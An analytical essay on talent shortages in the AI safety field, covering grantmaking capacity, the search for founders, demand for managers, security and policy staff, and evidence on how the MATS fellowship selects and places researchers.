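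Scher thought the field was closest to the bottom right. In that case, more grantmakers would be valuable if "active grantmaking" works. Active grantmaking means deciding what organisation is missing, finding someone to start it and persuading them to take the money. Scher suspected this was very hard, and he had not seen evidence to justify confidence in it. He also noted that almost everyone thinks their own team needs more people.

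Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove mathematically that software does what it should, is an encouraging example. In 2024 Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to found something ambitious. They started Theorem, which won a place at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and then raised money from investors at a high valuation. Gross and Agrawal say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

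MATS was a student side project when Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first programme had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 fellows at a time. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe.

Coefficient's staff chose these cases, and nobody has published how many similar attempts failed. Theorem's valuation shows that investors like the company, but it isn't evidence that the company has made AI safer. Grants can also turn out badly. For example, one commenter thought Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. The biggest gap in the case for hiring more grantmakers is the lack of evidence on whether active grantmaking usually succeeds.

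Another doubt came from Buhl, who had done some work at an incubator for new organisations and had found that starting one yourself usually does more good than getting other people to start a couple. A vision is difficult to pass on, and anyone talented enough to carry it out is probably already doing something as good or better. If that is generally true, some of the people Coefficient wants as grantmakers would be more useful as founders.

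### The missing vacancies

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that it was hiring aggressively and that staff time was the main limit on its impact. By 15 October its careers page listed no open jobs.

The most likely explanation for the empty page is timing. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for would-be founders mentions that the organisation had just finished a hiring round for its AI programmes. New staff need training, and a team without enough managers cannot keep adding people even when it has too much work. The shortage may still be real, but someone who reads about an urgent need for grantmakers may have no job to apply for.

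Other funders also had few openings. On 1 November, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis were accepting only general expressions of interest. The OpenAI Foundation listed 15 posts, according to Manifund, including two for programme officers working on AI resilience.

Funders can also get more help without hiring full-time staff. Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen part-time evaluators, including Alexander. In MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a training placement with Mendel as a mentor, fellows investigate grants and look for projects that Coefficient could help to start. In global health, Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers between $200,000 and more than $50 million to people who will build new funds, each able to place at least $100 million over the next few years.

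### Project Tailwind and the search for founders

Grantmakers and founders can partly substitute for each other. Muehlhauser acknowledges that founders are scarce too, but says a grantmaker with more time can find more of them, often outside Coefficient's usual circle. In December 2025 Coefficient was already recruiting people to look for founders full-time. *help us find founders for new ai safety projects* lists some of the work Coefficient wanted founders to start, such as spotting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use, verifying international AI treaties and helping companies and countries to defuse a crisis.

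Project Tailwind, which began on 9 September 2026, extends that search. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls talented people the main constraint on progress and describes a network of scouts, a reward for successful referrals, and pitch days with partner organisations. There are three levels of funding:

| Level | Amount | Purpose | Usual period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea, test it and build a team | 9–18 months |
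| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch an organisation and help it grow | 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Back an outstanding founding team, or expand an organisation with a strong record | Not stated |

Someone can apply for the first level without a legal organisation. If the idea goes well, they can ask for more after three months rather than waiting for the grant to run out. Founders may pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries. Coefficient Giving will also consider public benefit corporations, but not other for-profit companies.

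Coefficient expects founders to have a convincing plan for reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and it especially wants people with strong technical skills or experience of building a company, nonprofit or complex system. It advises them to speak first to anyone already working on the problem, since a new team inside an existing organisation may be better than a new organisation. Software filters out ideas that are off-topic or seem AI-generated, and Coefficient does not expect to answer everyone.

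Tailwind shows that Coefficient believes founders are scarce and is willing to spend a lot of money finding them. It cannot yet show whether Coefficient is right, because even the shortest pre-seed grants would not normally end until the middle of 2027.

Would-be founders can also go to incubators. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, the Constellation Incubator, Halcyon Futures and BlueDot. Other organisations come out of training programmes. Apollo Research began at MATS, which reports that 10 per cent of the people who took part before 2025 later founded an AI safety organisation. That share is surprisingly high if founders are so rare, though it includes founders of organisations of any size or quality.

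Zurek looked through about three years of published material and found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. She found mostly anecdotes. She guessed that people start a few dozen organisations a year at most and that perhaps only a few have much impact. She knew of no incubator that had published evidence of a shortage. She also guessed that the field could use more founders, but thought it might already have enough potential founders and too little support for them.

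Zurek also suggests why people who could start an organisation might not. Incubators and donors want founders with some credibility in the field, which people usually gain through research. That shuts out many good managers and favours researchers who may not be good at running an organisation. Founders also take on more risk and responsibility than researchers, often without more pay or status.

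One way to widen the pool is to let different people spot a problem, design the solution and run the organisation. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) proposes this and gives two examples. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for a shorter idea, then helps to find donors and a project leader. Atlas Computing wants to employ people full-time to find neglected problems and plan ways to solve them. Both approaches would suit people with good ideas who do not want to run an organisation, and capable managers who have no idea of their own. However, they still depend on finding such managers and persuading them to carry out someone else's plan.

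Incubators could help settle whether founders are scarce by publishing how many people apply, how many places stay empty for lack of good candidates, and how many of the resulting organisations survive. Coefficient could do the same for Tailwind. If Coefficient set aside money for a well-planned project and still could not find anyone to lead it after a serious search, that would be good evidence that founders are scarce. If capable founders applied and Coefficient took months to reply, grantmakers would be what is scarce.

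## The view that experienced staff are short

Muehlhauser pointed out that Coefficient Giving can hire only so many recent graduates before it needs more experienced people to manage them. Many research organisations describe the same problem. They have money to grow and plenty of keen applicants, but too few people who can direct others' work or run a larger organisation.

### How supervision limits hiring

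A junior researcher needs someone to help choose a question, spot mistakes in an experiment and decide when to give up on an idea. A senior researcher can do this properly for only a few people at a time. Once an organisation's senior researchers have no time left, hiring another junior researcher adds little, even if the organisation can easily afford the salary.

Suppose a research group has $2 million a year for new staff, enough to hire ten people at $200,000 each. Its two senior researchers can each supervise four juniors and already have three each, so together they can take on two more. Each new senior researcher would need no supervision and could supervise four juniors.

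| New senior researchers the group finds | Juniors it can then hire | Total hired | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | $600,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | $0 |

A bigger budget would make no difference in the first two rows. Hiring one senior researcher lets the group fill five more junior posts. If it hires two, it can supervise ten new juniors but pay for only eight, so it is then short of money.

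Limited time for supervision also explains why employers reject people who could do useful work. A senior researcher with 12 hours a week to spare can supervise two juniors who need six hours each, or six who need two. An applicant's independence can therefore matter more to the employer than their salary. Hiring the wrong person also takes up a place that someone else could have used.

In 2024 yams (a username), Jones and colleagues published a report for the MATS fellowship on the field's hiring needs. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, commented that managers were the team's most important hires at the time. One of the report's writers replied with a rule of thumb that a manager lets an organisation take on five to ten more researchers, is responsible for about half of what the team produces, and is therefore worth two and a half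 to five employees. This holds only if the organisation can find those researchers.

### What employers report

John Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS at the end of 2025 give the fullest account of the supervision limit. He spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies, mostly about technical work. They described organisations that had money but could not train juniors, and so hired people who could set their own direction and contribute straight away.

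These employers most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. They give little weight to academic references because professors praise all their students. A three-month fellowship is more informative, but it is often too short to show whether someone can work well without close supervision. Some employers suggested four-week trials instead, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

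A few of the larger organisations, however, had people free to supervise new hires and could not recruit because of internal limits on staff numbers. AI companies often assigned existing engineers, who knew the company's software, to build safety measures into products.

Teichman summarised his impressions and did not count answers, so readers cannot tell whether three interviewees mentioned supervision or twenty did. MATS, which raises money to train researchers, also chose the organisations. But the main finding does not obviously help MATS raise money, since it suggests that employers struggle to use many of the junior people such programmes produce.

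Benjamin Todd and Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of organisations in the field in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* reports that these leaders found it hardest to hire excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The last two groups are defined partly by language or citizenship, which people would not gain from years of work in AI safety.

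Several leaders also thought that talented people, or people who had spent one to three years building a relevant skill, might need only a short course or fellowship to be ready for jobs outside technical research. What counts as "experienced" can therefore vary widely between jobs. Three years in a government ministry may be enough for a policy group, while a research lead usually needs much longer to develop the necessary judgement.

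The survey appeared in a newsletter for job seekers, which does not say how 80,000 Hours chose the leaders or how many gave each answer. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career guide from July 2026, places more emphasis on seniority. It reports that in two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, organisations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts.

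Some of this difficulty is common to all AI work. In Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), 35 per cent of British organisations struggled to fill AI posts, and one of the main reasons was that candidates lacked work experience.

Job advertisements provide a much larger sample. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 posts in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. Anthropic accounted for 253 of these posts. Again, one post can have several skill labels.

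| Type of post | Number | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 3,654 | Research 43%, policy 24%, software engineering 21%, operations 19%, information security 19%, management 14% |
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
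| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |
| Leadership posts at any employer | 349 | Management 52%, operations 36%, policy 34%, strategy 27% |

The four types of employer account for only 1,700 of the posts, or 47 per cent. Many of the other employers, especially small companies, did not fit clearly into one of these groups.

These figures show which skills employers want, but not which are hardest to find. An organisation might fill a research post in a month and spend a year looking for a chief of staff, but the figures would count each post once. Only 8.6 per cent of leadership posts had a research label, so good researchers are not the obvious people to recruit as leaders. However, the board labels only the main skills, and many leaders probably need to understand research even if they don't do it.

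The sample has other weaknesses. Organisations fill some jobs without advertising them, probably including many of the most senior ones. The UK AI Security Institute advertised 215 of the 386 public-sector posts, and only about 12 per cent of the other public-sector posts called for software engineering. Until mid-2024 the operations label also covered strategy, so the true share for operations may be closer to 15 per cent.

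### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

yams and colleagues interviewed 31 people in the field for their 2024 report and divided researchers into three types:

- Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. They usually work on a research agenda that someone else has set, although the best also develop good judgement about what to study.
- Connectors found new agendas. They link theory to experiments and decide which questions are worth asking. One example is Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research.
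- Amplifiers understand research well enough to do some themselves, but are most useful managing people and projects or explaining the work to others.

If a team wanted to find out whether AI models hide their aims, a Connector might propose a new way to detect this. An Iterator would test dozens of versions of the method and find where it fails. An Amplifier would help the team agree on priorities, coach its newer members and make sure the result reaches the people who could use it. Many experienced researchers can do more than one of these jobs.

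What employers wanted in 2024 depended on their size:

| Employer | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |

The smallest organisations were generally short of money, and their founders could do most of the managing. Organisations began to need Amplifiers badly at around 20 staff. The large grants of 2026 may therefore have worsened the shortage of managers by letting more organisations grow past that size at once.

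Teichman found that by late 2025 employers still strongly preferred Iterators for technical research, but demand for Amplifiers was growing. Most of the technical organisations he interviewed also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. These are predictions, and Teichman told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 report had held up.

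Employers' answers are also a poor guide to how many Connectors the field needs. A commenter on the 2024 report compared the method to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small research groups exist to pursue their founder's idea and have little use for someone with a rival idea. That person might do a lot of good by starting another group, but no existing employer would advertise for someone to do that.

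### Research leads and research managers

A research lead chooses the questions, plans the work and is responsible for its quality. The most important skill is "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are promising and how large a project to attempt. MATS describes it as perhaps the hardest skill to develop. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, employers describe the ideal lead as a recognised expert who has published good work, asks questions that open up new research and has a strong professional network.

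The evidence for this shortage is fairly strong. The employers who spoke to MATS and BlueDot described much the same problem, and METR could not find enough people despite offering very high pay. But BlueDot and MATS both train people for the field, and BlueDot's article ends by advertising its own free course. When yams and colleagues checked the common claim that research leadership is the field's main limit, they found it only partly true. It applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and even there the ability to work with people often mattered more than original ideas.

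A research manager helps other people do research well, for example by agreeing goals with them, helping when a project gets stuck, commenting on drafts and introducing them to someone who has solved a similar problem. MATS employs research managers in Berkeley and London to support its fellows. These managers need to understand the research, but not as deeply as the people doing it.

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, told 80,000 Hours that research management was a substantial bottleneck. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (80,000 Hours, 2026) explains that the work requires familiarity with the field, management experience and skill with people. Most people who have all three would rather do research themselves.

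Pay may be another reason. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Manager, AI Safety* advertisement offers $100,000 to $145,000, and its *Research Manager* advertisement, for a post in London, offers £60,000 to £90,000. Someone able to do either job could often earn more as a researcher or engineer. Employers might find more managers if they paid them better and gave them as much credit as they give researchers.

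Only 148 posts on the 80,000 Hours board, or 4 per cent, combined research with management. This low share is consistent with Kidd's view, since one manager can support several researchers and many organisations promote their own staff. But the claim that these posts are especially hard to fill comes largely from MATS, which has to fill such posts itself.

### Security engineers

Security engineers protect AI models and the computers that run them. They limit who can copy a model, look for weaknesses an attacker could use, and investigate suspicious activity. Some work closely with researchers, for example to keep an AI system from escaping its test environment.

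Demand for security engineers is highest at AI companies. Six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) placed 314 of the 683 information security posts on the 80,000 Hours board. About two-fifths of those posts also required software engineering, so a specialist who can build secure systems has more options than one who only writes security policies. Regulators and research groups need some of the same skills. Muehlhauser said that a specialist information security post at Coefficient more or less requires several years' experience.

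The advertisements are good evidence that employers want these staff, but not that such staff are scarce. Employers can also recruit from the large cybersecurity industry, so they don't have to wait for AI safety programmes to train people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds very few programmes that prepare people for this work and favours creating more, but warns that better AI hacking tools could change which skills employers need.

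### Policy specialists and political operators

A policy specialist turns knowledge about AI into rules that a government could use. For example, a specialist might explain to officials what a safety test can and cannot detect, then draft a requirement for companies to run it and report the results. The 80,000 Hours job board had 414 posts that combined research and policy skills, more than for any other pair of skills.

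MATS found that many people with strong technical skills did not know which government agencies exist, how Congress works or how officials make regulations. People usually learn this by working in government or with someone who has, since much of it isn't written down. 80,000 Hours suggests that one to three years of general policy experience is plenty. This experience can include legal work, studying legislation and responding to public consultations.

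Location and nationality make the search harder. People who work on American policy usually need to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those who work on European policy often need to be in Brussels. Some government jobs also require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. A group may therefore have hundreds of applicants but only a few who could legally take the job.

There is less evidence about policy jobs than about technical research. Teichman conducted fewer interviews about governance, and the conclusions about governance in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* are its least certain. The paper reports that at least a few policy and governance fellowships left places empty despite having many applicants. That could mean few applicants were suitable, or that the programmes set their standards too high.

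Political operators get proposals adopted. If a specialist has drafted a rule on reporting AI accidents, an operator might find a legislator to sponsor it, discover why a committee chair objects and work out which changes would win enough votes. Operators need contacts and a sense of timing, and they have to work with people they disagree with and accept compromises. BlueDot's description of a policy lead includes many of the same skills, along with experience working directly with government.

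The evidence for a shortage of operators is weaker still. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies on unpublished data that others cannot check. The experienced British lobbyist found only one or two suitable vacancies, which suggests that some advocacy groups may lack the money to hire such people.

### Heads of operations and field-builders

A head of operations, often called a chief operating officer, makes sure that an organisation can hire, pay, organise and keep its staff. They may run recruitment and plan events in a group of ten, but manage specialists and decide how teams should work together in a group of 60. A chief of staff supports the chief executive more directly, and might run an important hiring round or lead a project that the chief executive has no time for.

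Employers generally find accountants and lawyers outside the AI safety community without much trouble, but they have more difficulty finding senior people who can make strategic decisions. 80,000 Hours describes a strong candidate as someone who has led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30 or more, or from 30 to 100 or more. It knows of a nonprofit that wanted to grow from about 40 staff to 80 in a year. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several years' less management experience to get someone who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy.

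This is one of the better-supported shortages, since chiefs of staff or senior operations staff come up in both of 80,000 Hours' accounts and in other published interviews. But it does not affect every organisation equally. For *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili, who were trying to move into the field themselves, gathered seven interviews and one written reply from people at AI safety organisations. A leader at one small, established research organisation said hiring operations staff was not a major problem, because a recommendation had led them to the right person. Others described researchers who took over management out of duty and had to learn it on the job.

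Poor record-keeping may also make operations staff seem scarcer than they are. One interviewee worked at a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made past decisions, so the interviewee had to ask one former staff member after another. A new manager at such an organisation takes longer to become useful, and the organisation loses the same knowledge again when that manager leaves.

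Field-builders run fellowships and conferences, advise people on careers, and introduce candidates to employers. They need to know which organisations are doing good work and what kinds of people those organisations lack. Their mistakes can affect many people. For example, if a field-builder's course teaches skills that employers no longer want, everyone who takes it may struggle to find a job.

Topaz, agucova and Bates argue in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that the field needs generalists more urgently than researchers. From their own experience and what other organisations told them, they report that research posts often attract dozens of suitable applicants. Other posts may attract hundreds of applicants, but only zero to five who meet the basic requirements. They estimate that the few programmes dedicated to field-building lead to just five to ten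 hires a year.

The post also promoted a three-month residency for generalists run by two training organisations, Kairos and Constellation. It does not name the employers, so readers cannot check the numbers of applicants. The basic requirements included general competence, strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety, so a less demanding employer would have counted more people as suitable.

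### Whether employers search too narrowly

Critics think employers have worsened some of these shortages by looking mostly among people they already know. In Linnik and Ismaili's interviews, people usually got operations and other generalist jobs through personal connections. Some hiring managers also found it hard to judge experience in consulting, government or ordinary charities, so a candidate who had run a large programme elsewhere could look less suitable than a junior one who had attended relevant conferences.

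In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek claimed that there were almost no experienced field-builders to recruit from outside the community. One commenter objected strongly, suggesting that employers were looking in the wrong places. The commenter pointed out that the Sierra Club, an environmental group founded in the nineteenth century, has branches in every American state and around four million members. Trade unions, religious groups and voter registration campaigns also employ people who recruit volunteers, train local leaders and hold organisations together.

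Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no shared professional community and their job titles rarely mention field-building. The obstacle is real, but a determined recruiter could overcome much of it by contacting organisers at a few large unions and campaign groups.

Another commenter objected that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States, Britain and the European Union, and that the few open to applicants elsewhere are mainly for technical people. Citizenship rules and the need to meet politicians in person partly explain this in policy work, but not why an employer would overlook a good research manager in Nairobi or São Paulo who could work remotely. The leaders who told 80,000 Hours that they wanted Mandarin speakers and European citizens have a practical reason to search more widely.

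Employers' best answer is that many of these jobs need close knowledge of the field. 80,000 Hours explains that senior staff have to decide which projects matter most, often in organisations whose leaders expect AI to transform society within a few years. Someone who does not understand that expectation might plan a five-year expansion when the organisation wants to do as much as it can in two years. Small teams also have little time to train newcomers, and people work together better if they care about the same goal.

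People disagree about how long it takes to gain this knowledge. Several people told Linnik and Ismaili that a capable senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks. They gave the example of someone with no AI safety experience who joined an organisation, learned quickly and greatly improved its work. A commenter on Topaz and colleagues' post, who did similar work at a think tank, thought two or three weeks would be enough for a good programme manager. One of the post's co-authors disagreed. In his experience it could take months and often did not work at all, which made such hires expensive and risky for a small organisation.

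Both could be right about different jobs. The manager of a small fellowship may have to decide within days which research areas to include, and a newcomer could easily choose badly. Someone who sets up a payroll system or organises travel needs much less knowledge of AI, and 80,000 Hours agrees that employers usually expect less of it for well-defined jobs like these.

Even for senior posts, waiting for the ideal candidate can delay the work. If an experienced outsider needs three months to learn about AI safety and an employer expects to spend nine months finding someone who already knows it, the outsider would be useful six months sooner. The outsider might never learn enough, but the employer's search might also find no one.

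Employers can reduce the risk by hiring someone for a short project first. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that organisations underuse temporary and consulting work. For example, an organiser from another movement could spend two months running a conference while the employer sees how quickly they learn about AI safety and how well they work with researchers.

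## Whether newcomers can be absorbed

An employer can try out an experienced outsider on a short project, but most people who want to enter AI safety are much earlier in their careers. Appeals for talent are good advice for them if a fellowship can make them useful to organisations, but if organisations have too few experienced staff to use more juniors, the appeals will lead many of them to spend months preparing for jobs that do not exist.

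### How MATS selects and trains people

MATS runs a 12-week research fellowship, mainly in Berkeley and London. *Autumn 2026*, by MATS, describes an application process in which applicants first choose from seven broad tracks, including experimental research, policy and founding organisations. Those who advance apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. Later steps vary by stream and can include reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews (MATS, 2026).

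The fullest account of how this works is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis that seems to be an internal working document produced partly with AI tools. It is not an official MATS publication, so its figures need some caution. It gives these approximate numbers for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,200 | 100% |
| Could apply to mentors' streams | 600 | 27% |
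| Received an offer | 120 | 5.5% |
| Went on the waiting list | 63 | 3% |

An AI model screened the applications and marked them against set criteria. Mentors then ranked the applicants who reached their streams. Using AI this way is unusual if Zurek is right that most programme staff distrust AI reviews of CVs, except for rejecting obviously unsuitable people.

In the experimental track, research skills made up 50 per cent of an applicant's mark, technical skills 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS reduced the research mark by 15 per cent if the applicant's experience was only loosely related to the chosen streams, and by 40 per cent if it was from a distant field. An applicant given eight out of ten in all three categories would score 8.0 with directly relevant experience but 6.4 with experience from a distant field. This formula favours people who are already close to the field,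 although MATS says it looks for people whom other routes overlook.

Most fellows work on their own project, which they plan with their mentor. Some mentors give detailed technical advice, while others mostly discuss the general direction. Each fellow also has a research manager. Fellows write a research plan and present a poster at the end. In the winter 2027 programme, MATS will pay them $6,400 a month and cover housing, meals and travel.

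About three-quarters of fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS decides who can stay by consulting their mentors and having their work reviewed blind. It expects these fellows to work much more independently. About 60 per cent of all the time people spend at MATS falls in this extension. MATS has also launched a residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months.

The long extension matters because employers want people who need little supervision. A fellow who has spent a year on research may be much easier to employ than someone who has finished only a 12-week project. But MATS still has to find mentors for that year, and donors have to pay for it.

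### The number of fellows

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish fellowships in 2026. MATS has reported that 80 per cent of its earlier alumni went on to work in the field. If the same share of the 2026 fellows did so, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join in one year, more than the whole field had in the 2025 count.

Supervision would be an even tighter limit. If one senior researcher can supervise four juniors, 1,600 newcomers would need 400 supervisors. The 2025 count included only about 600 technical staff across all levels, and many of the senior ones were already supervising juniors.

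The large grants of 2026 will create many new jobs, but probably not enough for growth on that scale. The count of fellows overstates the number of people looking for a job, because some take several programmes and others return to a degree. Even so, it seems unlikely that as many as four in five of the 2026 fellows could soon find paid work in the field.

MATS accepts 5.5 per cent of applicants, which is relatively high for a well-known programme, since many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent, according to research that Zurek had not yet published. Many also take fewer people than they have room for, and Zurek suspects that they lose many promising applicants.

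### What the placement figures show

MATS has published three figures for how many former fellows work in the field:

| Source | Alumni covered | Share | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey in 2024 | 72 people from the first four programmes | 78% | Jobs, internships and independent alignment research |
| Call for autumn 2026 fellows | Everyone who graduated before 2025 | 80% | Work in AI safety or security |
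| Call for winter 2027 fellows | Everyone who graduated before 2026 | 75% | Work in AI safety or security |

People usually repeat the 80 per cent figure from MATS's call for autumn 2026 fellows, but the 75 per cent figure is newer. Adding 2025 graduates lowered the share. MATS does not explain the change, but these graduates have had less time to find work, and jobs may also have become harder to get.

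The 2024 survey shows how uncertain these figures can be. Only 46 per cent of the alumni MATS was studying replied, which implies that there were about 157 in total. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents did, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. It was probably somewhere between these extremes, but people who had left the field had less reason to reply.

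The 78 per cent also counted independent researchers, who made up 29 per cent of respondents. Only 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment. Some independent researchers choose to work that way, and others do so because nobody has hired them. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short grants too stressful.

At the time, MATS said it was separately finding out where each former fellow worked because the survey was incomplete. The later figures may therefore use better data, but MATS doesn't explain in the calls for applicants how it calculated them.

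A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. MATS chooses people who are already capable and keen to work on AI safety, so many of them would probably have entered the field without it. If 80 per cent of fellows found work in the field, but so did 50 per cent of equally strong people who just missed a place, MATS would have raised the share by only 30 percentage points. MATS could get a useful comparison by following the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list for two years to see how many enter the field anyway.

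Former MATS fellows think the programme helped them. In 78 per cent of answers about publications in the 2024 survey, they said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. A 2025 survey asked how MATS had helped. According to an unsigned analysis of its results on MATS alumni, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A reference can help one candidate get a job ahead of another without adding anyone to the field, while better skills can increase the amount of useful work.

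The same analysis is a poor guide to where alumni work. In its table, all 18 respondents from the newest group work at leading AI companies and 94 per cent work at AI safety organisations, so the categories must overlap almost completely. Its summary gives much lower shares for safety organisations than the table. The survey was also voluntary and attracted mostly engaged and successful alumni.

The best evidence from other programmes is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI. His data also suggested that about 80 per cent stayed in the field. But he mainly found people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who left the field may not list it. He also judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety. More than 10 per cent of the fellows did another fellowship afterwards, which suggests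 that one programme is often not enough to get a job.

All nine programmes were meant to lead directly to work. Shorter, remote or introductory courses probably have lower placement rates. Zurek thinks even the average for late-stage fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80 per cent, so someone choosing a little-known programme cannot assume that 80 per cent of its graduates will get jobs.

### The chance of getting at least one offer

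If someone applied to ten programmes that each accept 3 per cent of applicants, and every decision were independent, the chance of ten rejections would be 0.97 to the power of ten, or about 74 per cent. That leaves about a 26 per cent chance of at least one offer.

Programmes often want the same people, however. A contributor to the discussion of *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* noted that organisations often look for very similar skills. Suppose one applicant in ten has the background that every programme prefers:

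| Group | Share of applicants | Chance at each programme | Chance of at least one offer from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred background | 10% | 21% | 91% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| All applicants | 100% | 3% | 18% |

Each programme still accepts 3 per cent of applicants, but the share who get at least one offer falls from 26 to 18 per cent because more of the offers go to the same people. If all ten programmes chose the same people, only 3 per cent would get an offer. Almost nobody in this example has odds close to the average, so it is a poor guide for any one person.

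Programmes want different things. Zurek points out that a strong candidate for MATS may not suit Astra, another fellowship, and vice versa. So it is worth applying elsewhere after one rejection. After ten rejections, though, a person in this example would have only about a 1 per cent chance of belonging to the preferred group. They would have learned more about what programmes want than about whether they could do the work.

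Applying can take a long time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes an unsuccessful MATS application that took 22 hours: four on the general form, thirteen on applications to streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Some of that work could be reused because other programmes ask similar questions, and MATS has since shortened its first form to one or two hours for most people.

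Zurek suggests that programmes could waste less of this effort by telling applicants when they met the standard but were turned down for lack of space. Programmes could also share the names of strong candidates, with their permission, and let them go straight to another programme's interview.

### How well selection predicts later work

For several years MATS used a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. The unsigned analysis compares the results with admissions and with mentors' later ratings in *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*:

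| Programme | Chance that an admitted applicant outscored one who was not | Correlation between test score and mentor's rating | Fellows in the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 70% | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 78% | 0.02 | 71 |

A useless test would give 50 per cent in the second column. Test scores were therefore clearly related to who got in, but among those admitted, higher scorers did not receive better ratings from their mentors.

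That doesn't prove coding skill is unimportant. MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, and someone with a low test score usually needed another strength to get in, which could hide a real link between coding skill and good research. The groups were also small enough for a weak positive link to go unnoticed. But MATS would need other evidence to justify giving the test much weight, and the analysis recommends using it less or dropping it.

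Using more information improved the predictions, but not very reliably. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines test scores with education and, for two programmes, reviewers' marks. Together, these accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings across the three groups. Each group had only 55 to 67 people, so some of the apparent accuracy was probably due to chance.

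Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure. A mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to give high marks for everything, and most mentors had chosen the fellows they were rating. Following fellows for several years and having independent researchers judge their work would be a better test.

Even a fairly good selection process would miss many of the best people. Suppose application marks explained 25 per cent of the variation in later performance across all 2,200 applicants, and both were normally distributed. If MATS chose the 110 applicants with the highest marks, it would pick only about 27 of the 110 who would go on to perform best.

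Rejecting people with very low marks is probably safer than choosing between candidates near the cutoff. In the analysis, mentors almost never ranked people whose marks were in the bottom tenth of those who reached the streams. But this only shows that the marks agreed with the mentors' choices, not that the rejected people would have done badly.

Some evidence suggests that a bigger intake need not lower quality. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four MATS programmes, and mentors considered about 25 to 35 per cent of fellows high quality each time. However, mentors may grade fellows only against others in the same programme. The steady average is also weak evidence of what would happen if MATS admitted 500 people instead of 120.

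### What automation may do to junior jobs

Even if the field can use many juniors now, that may not last. At the end of 2025, employers told MATS that they expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. AI agents were already writing entire software features for some teams at the leading AI companies.

These employers found that experienced engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did. A senior engineer notices when an AI system has designed a program badly and tells it how to fix the design. A junior engineer is more likely to accept the program because it works, and someone has to rewrite it later. Automation could therefore make juniors less useful and experienced people more valuable.

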